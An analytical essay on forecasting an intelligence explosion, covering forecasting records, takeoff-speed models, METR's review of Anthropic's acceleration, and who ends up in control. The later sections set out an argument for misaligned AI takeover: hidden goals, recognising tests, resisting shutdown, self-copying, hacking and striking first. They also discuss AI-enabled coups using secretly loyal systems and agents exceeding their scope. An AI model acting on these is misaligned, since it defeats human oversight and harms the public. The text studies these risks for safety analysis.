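Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. On average, nuclear specialists gave a probability of 72% to the cases in which a country did become a declared nuclear power and 9% to the others. But specialists in border disputes did no better than other educated people.

The nuclear result rests on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of success, and they admit that they asked easy questions in a placid period. A forecast of the aftermath of an intelligence explosion would cover fast-moving subjects in a turbulent period.

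The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The nuclear specialists said 5% on average and the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. People who dismiss rare upheavals may therefore look like the best forecasters until one happens. Over a hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war, 40% and 42%, so choosing the group with the better record would barely change the forecast.

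### Why older forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found very few. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count.

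Precise forecasts had other problems. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, only a few per cent too high. But this may not have taken much skill, since population changes slowly, and Muehlhauser found that such exercises rarely allowed a comparison with a simple method such as extending the trend. Most forecasters gave no probabilities. The people who ran even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

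Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of at least 400 old forecasts, which treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study scored it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

### The record on AI

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about the aftermath only in the broadest terms. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within thirty.

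The questionnaire offered five options for the long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". On average, respondents gave a 24% probability to the best option and 18% to the worst, which meant an existential catastrophe. These averages depend heavily on who replied. People from two conferences on artificial general intelligence gave the worst option 24%, while the most cited AI researchers gave it 8%, and the conference-goers were more than twice as likely to respond. The scale also left out most of what readers would want to know about the aftermath, such as who governs and how people earn a living.

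Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. In a large 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some delay makes sense, because firms need time to adopt the machines, but probably few respondents had a considered view that adoption would take 69 years. A year earlier, the median date for full automation had been 2164.

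The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a more careful method. Tetlock and his colleagues had 169 people make forecasts, debate them and revise them. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Most questions in the contest that identified the first superforecasters were about events only one to six months ahead. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4% among superforecasters and about 3% among AI specialists.

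The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, scored the short-range questions in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems did better than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Forecasters who were more accurate about the first three years did not hold noticeably different views about the danger by 2100, so the scoring gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range view.

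*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes experts making the same mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The score is a rough measure because, according to a reader's comment, it represents only five problems out of fifteen.

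Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
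| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer for simple tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were mostly good on test scores and poor on revenue and public opinion. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting value, but Epoch AI thinks the forecast would still have been well short with the correct one. Epoch AI suggests forecasters had less good data about AI's effects on the world than about test scores. If so, the aftermath of an intelligence explosion should be even harder to forecast, since there is no data about it. The survey results also don't help choose between long-range views, because people who expected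 machines to surpass all workers by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

These records mostly cover what AI systems can do, with a little on how the world has responded so far. No forecast of what follows an intelligence explosion can be checked yet.

### When forecasters suppose an acceleration

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people to assume that AI progress had sped up and say what they expected to follow. Eight had experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 were superforecasters.

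The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both increases in computing power and improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times as fast.

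The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When they assumed that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The two groups therefore largely agreed about what would cause an acceleration.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about its effects. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap between them widened in percentage points.

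The two groups may differ partly because they imagined different worlds. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but the superforecasters were split on this. Superforecasters also expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. With only 18 participants, some of whom differed by factors of roughly a thousand, the medians could easily have come out differently. The pilot is still useful because it shows that the groups disagree about what would follow an acceleration. Evidence that AI research has sped up, the subject of the next section, might settle whether there will be an acceleration without reducing that disagreement.

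In April and May 2026, the institute's much larger regular panel rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to a change comparable to electricity, 24% to one comparable to agriculture and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, and both groups expected more change than they had nine months earlier.

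Some other questions were about daily life in the United States over the next twenty years, and the answers would be hard to score in 2046. Among experts, 68% thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 58% thought it would make them better at making difficult decisions. The public agreed about relationships but was divided about decisions, with 37% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse.

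The panel has also made checkable forecasts. The median expert expected newcomers with at most a year's experience to make up 7.8% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2040, about the same as now and half the share in 2019. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032. But the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050, so most of its forecasts for 2040 probably describe a world before an intelligence explosion.

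### AI 2027 and the cost of detail

Unlike surveys, which collect separate numbers, scenarios have to fit events together. The best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In the autumn of 2027 the company finds signs that its best system is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee carries on and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control, though a few hold enormous power.

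The authors argued that writing a full story raises questions and connections that people can miss when they argue in general terms, and that others can later judge specific predictions. Sarma and colleagues also see value in scenarios that might not come true, noting that military planners prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

*AI 2027*'s February 2026 self-assessment found that most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but that measured progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the story. If the whole story ran at that pace, the committee would make its decision early in 2029. The assessment covered only the approach to an intelligence explosion, so it couldn't test either ending.

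Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, just as each extra inference weakens Hanson's picture of the ems. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true. The forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes from this kind of compounding that even trying to control for all the conditions in a long-range forecast feels futile.

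This goes too far, because the steps in a story about AI are rarely independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where AI research is easy to automate or one where it is hard. Each step has a 98% chance in the easy world and a 62% chance in the hard one, which still averages 80%. The chance of all ten steps is then

0.5 × 0.98^10 + 0.5 × 0.62^10 ≈ 0.41

or nearly four times as high. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. Steps can also work against each other. An early accident that frightens everybody may be likely, and so may a later race between companies, but the accident could make the race much less likely. With ten steps at 80% each, the chance of the whole story could be anything from 0% to 80%. A forecaster should therefore estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and not simply multiply the separate chances.

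An ending can also be much more likely than any single story that leads to it. If five mutually exclusive stories each have an 11% chance and all end with people losing control, that ending has at least a 55% chance. Showing that *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true in detail therefore doesn't show that either of its endings is unlikely.

### No past case to count

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Choosing those cases is difficult even for ordinary subjects. Of the 21 candidate countries in Tetlock's 1988 nuclear questions, three became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. Counting all of the world's roughly 200 countries would have cut the rate to 1.5%, but would have included places like Iceland and Fiji, which nobody suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

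Forecasters have no past intelligence explosions to count, so they have to choose an analogy for the aftermath of one. When the institute's panel compared AI with electricity, agriculture and the rise of humans, its members were partly disagreeing about which analogy fits.

The analogies also suggest different outcomes. Industry eventually made ordinary workers much richer, whereas farming probably left most people worse fed than their foraging ancestors for thousands of years. The rise of humans went badly for most other large animals, and it isn't obvious whether people would be in the position of the humans or the animals in an intelligence explosion. Averaging three cases that differ so much wouldn't give a forecaster a meaningful rate.

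### Forecasts that change what happens

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but governments and companies read forecasts about AI and may act on them. Suppose there would be a 60% chance of mass unemployment if nobody saw it coming, and that governments respond to warnings. For every 10 percentage points in the published forecast, they do enough to reduce the chance by 5 points. If the forecast is f, the actual chance is

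0.6 − 0.5 × f

Publishing a forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 30%, so the forecast would be wrong because people believed it. Only a forecast of 40% would still be accurate once published. This effect also makes forecasting records hard to interpret, since a warning that prevented the event looks the same afterwards as a false alarm.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Tetlock and colleagues note that if nuclear deterrence is fragile, governments might respond by speeding up their weapons programmes or by supporting disarmament. Superintelligence could present two rival governments with a similar choice. If both hear that the chance of a race is 10%, they may feel able to wait, but at 90% they may decide that waiting is too risky. Either forecast could be accurate once people believed it, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to favour publishing the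 safer one.

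## How fast AI improves itself

Rival governments can safely wait only if neither could pull far ahead of the other in the meantime. How far ahead one could get depends on takeoff speed, which depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

### A model of the feedback loop

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson described a simple model of AI improving itself. It assumes that AI systems already do all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays the same. Progress then has to come from software efficiency, the amount of useful work a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers.

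The extra researchers speed things up, but people and machines tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, or r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. The speed of the loop follows from r in four steps:

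1. Doubling cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so to double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling needs the same proportional increase from a larger total. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. By then the AI researchers get twice as much done per month, because efficiency has doubled.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

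Suppose r is exactly 1 and researchers have done 100 units of work so far. The next doubling takes another 100 units and the one after that takes 200, but by then there are in effect twice as many researchers, so both doublings take the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time. The last column of the table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

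| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

A small error in r can turn a forecast of slowing progress into one of runaway progress, though the difference takes a while to show. The first ten doublings take 7.2 years at r = 0.9 and 3.8 years at r = 1.1, a gap many institutions could cope with. The next ten take about 16 years at r = 0.9 and 2 years at r = 1.1.

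This is mathematically equivalent to the growth equation that Aghion and colleagues used, with φ = 1 − 1/r. When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 21 months at r = 1.9 and four and a half years at r = 1.2. No real software could become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen before then, and a forecaster needs that number as much as r itself.

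### Where the estimates of r come from

The most prominent recent estimate appears in GovAI's September 2026 paper, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites Ho and Whitfill, who studied past progress in three branches of AI research and got a best estimate of r for each, ranging from about 1.2 to 1.9. On that basis, the paper concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but it warns that the data are limited and the modelling assumptions simplified.

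If the first doubling again takes six months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 19 months at r = 1.9 and after about four years at r = 1.2. So even someone who accepted the whole range would not know whether society would have an election in which to react.

The range may also be too high. Suppose cumulative research on some kind of AI software has grown eightfold, which is three doublings, while the software's efficiency has risen 16-fold, which is four. Dividing four by three gives an r of 1.33. But the companies doing this research were also buying more chips for experiments. If the extra chips accounted for 1.5 of the four doublings, the researchers contributed only 2.5, and r falls to 0.83, which implies that progress would slow down.

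In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, research labour would multiply while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Past progress is a poor guide to what would happen then, because AI companies have expanded the two together.

### Whether computing power limits the loop

Much AI research consists of training a model with and without some change and comparing the results. A million AI researchers with no chips for experiments could do only theoretical work. How much this would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing power used for experiments.

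Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate that elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline version, researchers and chips are strong substitutes, so the loop could speed up without more chips. Their other version accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the leading models. In that version the elasticity is close to zero, so adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing.

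The same history can support both answers. Suppose a company has 100 times as much computing power for research as it once had, and its largest training run has also grown 100-fold. It can run 100 times as many experiments if small ones are informative, but no more than before if each has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model. GovAI draws the same distinction. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do.

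Better researchers could learn more from a fixed number of experiments by choosing better hypotheses, as Luuk's superintelligent agent did, but better choices could add nothing more once no experiments were wasted. More efficient software would also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. That would help a great deal if experiments could stay the same size, but hardly at all if they had to grow with the models.

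Chips are only one possible limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the strength of the loop by an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which research speeds up when algorithms get 1% better, and lists reasons it might fall. AI companies could run short of human labour, data, or the computing power to run experiments, run AI researchers or train new models. Considering these shortages separately is useful because a single value of r combines them.

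*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the shortage of human labour. In the model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person.

The second effect matters because the tasks people still do limit how fast research can go, as in Binder's example of the one task in twenty. If people must do 20% of the research tasks, research can go at most five times faster, and halving their share to 10% raises the limit to ten times. Running more copies of today's systems would therefore stop helping at this limit, which only more capable systems could raise. GovAI thinks indirect evidence suggests this limit need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

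However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Showing that AI can replace all human researchers therefore does not rule out Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate. More chips would ease the shortages. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI systems could improve software, help design chips, and help build chip factories. The last two would take longer to have an effect because of the physical delays in any construction.

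### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on the loop comes from a single company. METR worked with internal data from Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

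METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on that scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks these unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, though he concedes that someone could argue for that from the released models alone.

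An acceleration can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them here. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

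Public data suggest that one of those causes may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then progressed about two to three times as fast. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. But several other curves fitted almost as well. Reasoning models were also already on the market for much of the period that METR used as its baseline, so they probably can't account for all of the later acceleration at Anthropic.

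Anthropic's staff believed that AI was helping them much more than this. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

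The staff polled probably overestimated how much AI helped them, or AI sped up the parts of their jobs that mattered least to progress. Otherwise, twelve times as much research labour would have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast, so each doubling of labour would have raised the pace by about 15%. That would leave very little to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and would suggest that something other than labour, perhaps computing power for experiments, was already holding research back.

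METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, chips and data, and found no evidence of any that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in the result. The finding is weak evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, since a severe shortage of computing power for experiments should have been fairly easy to notice with the access METR had.

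METR also gave reasons its estimate of a doubling could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the acceleration could still grow as AI takes over more research tasks.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

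METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access to their models. Its researchers did not all agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate of a doubling is therefore best read as the judgement of informed people who saw the data.

The result surprised many of those people. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. He adds that a naive extrapolation would put AI that fully improves itself less than a year away.

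METR's report alone can't support that extrapolation, because the pace of research could double whether r is above or below 1. If AI assistance makes research twice as fast and r is 0.7, progress jumps when the assistance arrives, then slows as ideas get harder to find. If r is 1.2, the same jump is the start of runaway acceleration. The two cases would look much alike after one year. The simple model also assumes that AI does all of a company's work, while Anthropic's AI systems work mainly as assistants.

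### Evidence that would settle r

The most direct test is to time successive doublings of software efficiency. If the first takes six months, the sixth takes about 8.8 months at r = 0.9 and 4.4 months at r = 1.1, a difference that would be easy to detect. But by the end of the fifth doubling, software would already be 32 times as efficient. At r = 1.1, more than two years of the explosion would have passed, and at higher values of r the explosion would be over sooner. The test also gives a clear result only if AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, and neither is true at present.

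Randomised trials inside AI companies, which Whitfill and Wu hope to run, could give an answer earlier. A company could, for example, give some research teams twice as many chips for experiments, others twice as many AI researchers, and others both, then compare how much each group improves its software. If extra AI researchers helped only the teams that also had extra chips, the two inputs would be complements, and self-improvement would slow down without new hardware.

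Another useful test would be to rank 50 changes to a training method by how much they help a small model, then check whether the ranking holds for a model a thousand times larger. If it does, AI researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, and the baseline estimate by Whitfill and Wu becomes more credible. If it doesn't hold, the leading companies need large experiments and therefore many chips.

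How companies divide their research budgets would also provide evidence. GovAI wants governments to require companies to report this, along with how far AI has automated their research and how fast their models are improving. If AI researchers become cheap and plentiful while experiments remain scarce, a growing share of spending on experiments would be a sign of a low elasticity.

Companies already have much of this information. McCandlish's reason for withholding it applies especially to r, because a company that revealed exactly which inputs were speeding up its research would show competitors where to spend. Regulators or auditors could see the figures in confidence, but the public would then have to trust those regulators or auditors, as it now has to trust METR.

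Even a good estimate of r would describe only the recent past, and forecasters would still have to guess how long that value would last. It could fall as software approaches its limits, or rise if AI systems find an approach that human researchers missed.

### How speed changes the aftermath

A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If capability doubles every year, a company six months ahead of another is 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

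When progress is accelerating, the gap between a leader and a follower widens even if both companies follow the same path. Suppose r = 1.9, the first doubling takes six months, and the follower starts six months late. The leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, and about 90 times as efficient 15 months later, when the leader completes its tenth doubling. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones in this way, and that even the prospect of this could provoke an international conflict.

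If the leader's software is 64 times as efficient as a rival's, but the rival has eight times as many chips, the rival is only eight times behind in AI labour. It could catch up in an afternoon by stealing the leader's software. The gap also closes if progress stops. If software can't improve more than 1,000-fold, a follower six months behind catches up six months after the leader reaches that limit. The lead then matters only if the leader does something in those six months that the follower can't undo, such as disabling the follower's data centres.

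Faster change also gives institutions fewer chances to correct mistakes. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to notice a problem, write a rule and see whether it works. In the time software takes to improve 1,000-fold, shown in the table above, the regulator gets about 17 attempts at r = 0.7, two at r = 1.2 and one at r = 1.9. Even a clumsy regulator might end up with sensible rules after 17 attempts, but with only one, the outcome depends heavily on whether the first rule was any good, which nobody can predict from economics or physics. AI could help the regulator work faster, but some steps, such as waiting to see whether people comply, would still take time.

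People can also choose to go slower than r allows. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR's data end about six weeks after that call, which is too soon to tell whether it had any effect. A forecast of takeoff speed must therefore include a guess about politics as well as an estimate of r.

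Noah Smith argues, by contrast, that steady progress ends in the same place as an explosion. This seems largely right about technology. People or machines will probably discover much of what physics allows eventually, so the technology available in 2200 might be much the same whether the last 1,000-fold improvement in software took two years or 27.

It is much less convincing about who owns the technology and what rules the owners must follow. Over 27 years, a typical democracy holds six or seven national elections, patents expire, rivals copy each other's methods, and most of the people who were running companies and governments at the start retire. Most of those leaders would still be in their jobs after 20 months.

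## Who ends up in control

Leaders who keep their jobs through an intelligence explosion may still lose control of events. Control could pass to a small group of people or to AI systems pursuing their own goals, or it could stay with many people acting through parliaments, courts and markets.

The same technology would have opposite effects depending on who controlled it. One example is a police force of robots that never sleep and never disobey. Misaligned AI systems could use it to stop people from switching them off, a dictator could use it to arrest opponents before they organise, and a democracy could use it to enforce a court ruling against its own president.

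Who ends up in control also affects which forecasting methods work. Economic models are useful as long as many people own things, vote and trade. If a dozen people rule, the forecast depends on what those people want, and perhaps on who prevails when they disagree. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. A growth model might predict that civilisation's output quite well without showing whether any humans were still alive.

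### AI systems with goals of their own

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give the usual argument for expecting a takeover by misaligned AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems by rewarding what they do. This doesn't tell the developers why a system did it, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.
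2. A system may therefore acquire a goal that nobody intended and act on it only when its circumstances change. Tests may miss this, because leading systems can often recognise a test.
3. Almost any long-range goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stay switched on, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
4. A superintelligent system would be able to do both. It could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running.
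5. So people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or hostile. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who doesn't hate ants but floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam.

People who expect an AI system to become too strong to stop have a reason to shut it down now, and the system has a reason to act before they do. Either side might strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

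The argument is weakest at step 3, because an unintended goal need not be a long-range one. A system that learned to cheat on programming tests may have no goal that extends past the end of the test. Many unintended goals fit the training, but that is weak evidence that training will produce one. The likelihood depends on which goals training tends to produce, and nobody has a good theory of that.

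Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and do it. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes all such minds would reach the same moral conclusions and choose to act on them. A more promising reason for hope is that developers will probably encounter misaligned systems while they are still weak, and learn to correct them. But correcting whatever the tests reveal may also teach a system to behave well only during tests.

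Expert opinion doesn't settle who ends up in control. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though a system can seek power without getting it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found that it didn't justify extreme confidence either that misaligned, power-seeking systems are a major threat to humanity's survival or that they are no threat.

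In 2026, AI developers found that their agents had gone beyond the scope they had been given. This shows that present training doesn't reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. It is rather weak evidence about AI takeover, because it doesn't show that the agents wanted anything beyond their task, or that a superintelligence would.

Experiments could provide better evidence. One group of researchers could train a hidden goal into a system and give another group a month to find it, then repeat this with increasingly capable systems. If the searchers kept succeeding, step 2 would look much less worrying. If they began to fail as the systems improved, developers would have little reason to trust their own tests of a superintelligence. Even success would leave some doubt, because a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

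### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

States and firms serve human interests partly because people deliberately pressure them, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because they need people, which has this effect without anyone intending it. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking a revolt. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century and consumer spending is about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work better, this dependence would disappear. Nobody knows how well votes and boycotts would work without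 it, since no state has ever been able to do without its people.

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, and the pupils earn an extra $40 billion as a result, which it taxes at 30%. It gets back $12 billion, so even a government that cared nothing for children would build the schools. Once AI does most of the work, the same schooling might raise earnings by only $5 billion and bring in $1.5 billion in tax. Such a government would then keep the schools open only if somebody could make it pay for them.

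Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push everyone toward replacing people with AI. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officers fears falling behind its rivals. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do them. These pressures reinforce each other, because companies that get rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

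The loss of influence could be hard to notice. If people spend 70 units in an economy of 100, and a generation later spend 140 in an economy of 14,000, they are twice as rich but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, though those who own enough capital could keep bidding.

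The closest existing cases are states that live on oil revenue. They need little tax from citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues note that this makes governments depend less on what citizens want. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it had oil. But even the richest oil state needs people to serve in its police and army, and a state with superintelligence might not.

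Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People who face losing their jobs or influence organise, strike, found political parties and demand new laws, and they may do so well before the loss arrives. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a sharp break in society, which he calls a social singularity.

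Resistance seems likely, and a forecast that leaves it out is incomplete. Its success would depend heavily on timing. A general strike could paralyse a country in which machines do 20% of the work but would hardly disturb one in which they do 99%. People would therefore have the most leverage early, before they have much to complain about. If their incomes are also rising, as they would in relative disempowerment, it may be hard to persuade them to strike.

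A state would be growing less dependent on its citizens if the share of its revenue that came from taxing wages fell, or if it needed fewer people to keep order. Statistics on public revenue could show how far the first change has gone. Jedlička's argument would gain support if several countries passed laws reserving certain jobs for people and kept them for a decade despite a visible economic cost. If each country repealed its laws as soon as a competitor did, Kulveit and colleagues would look right about the pressure of competition.

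### Coups that need few people

Anyone seizing power in a country today needs help from many people, especially soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines what happens when AI can replace these people.

Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If AI systems can do the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a ruler who needs fewer people still depends on fewer who could refuse.

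Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways one person or a small group could use AI to take control. A head of state could insist on military AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys, and inspectors might not find it. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and persuasion.

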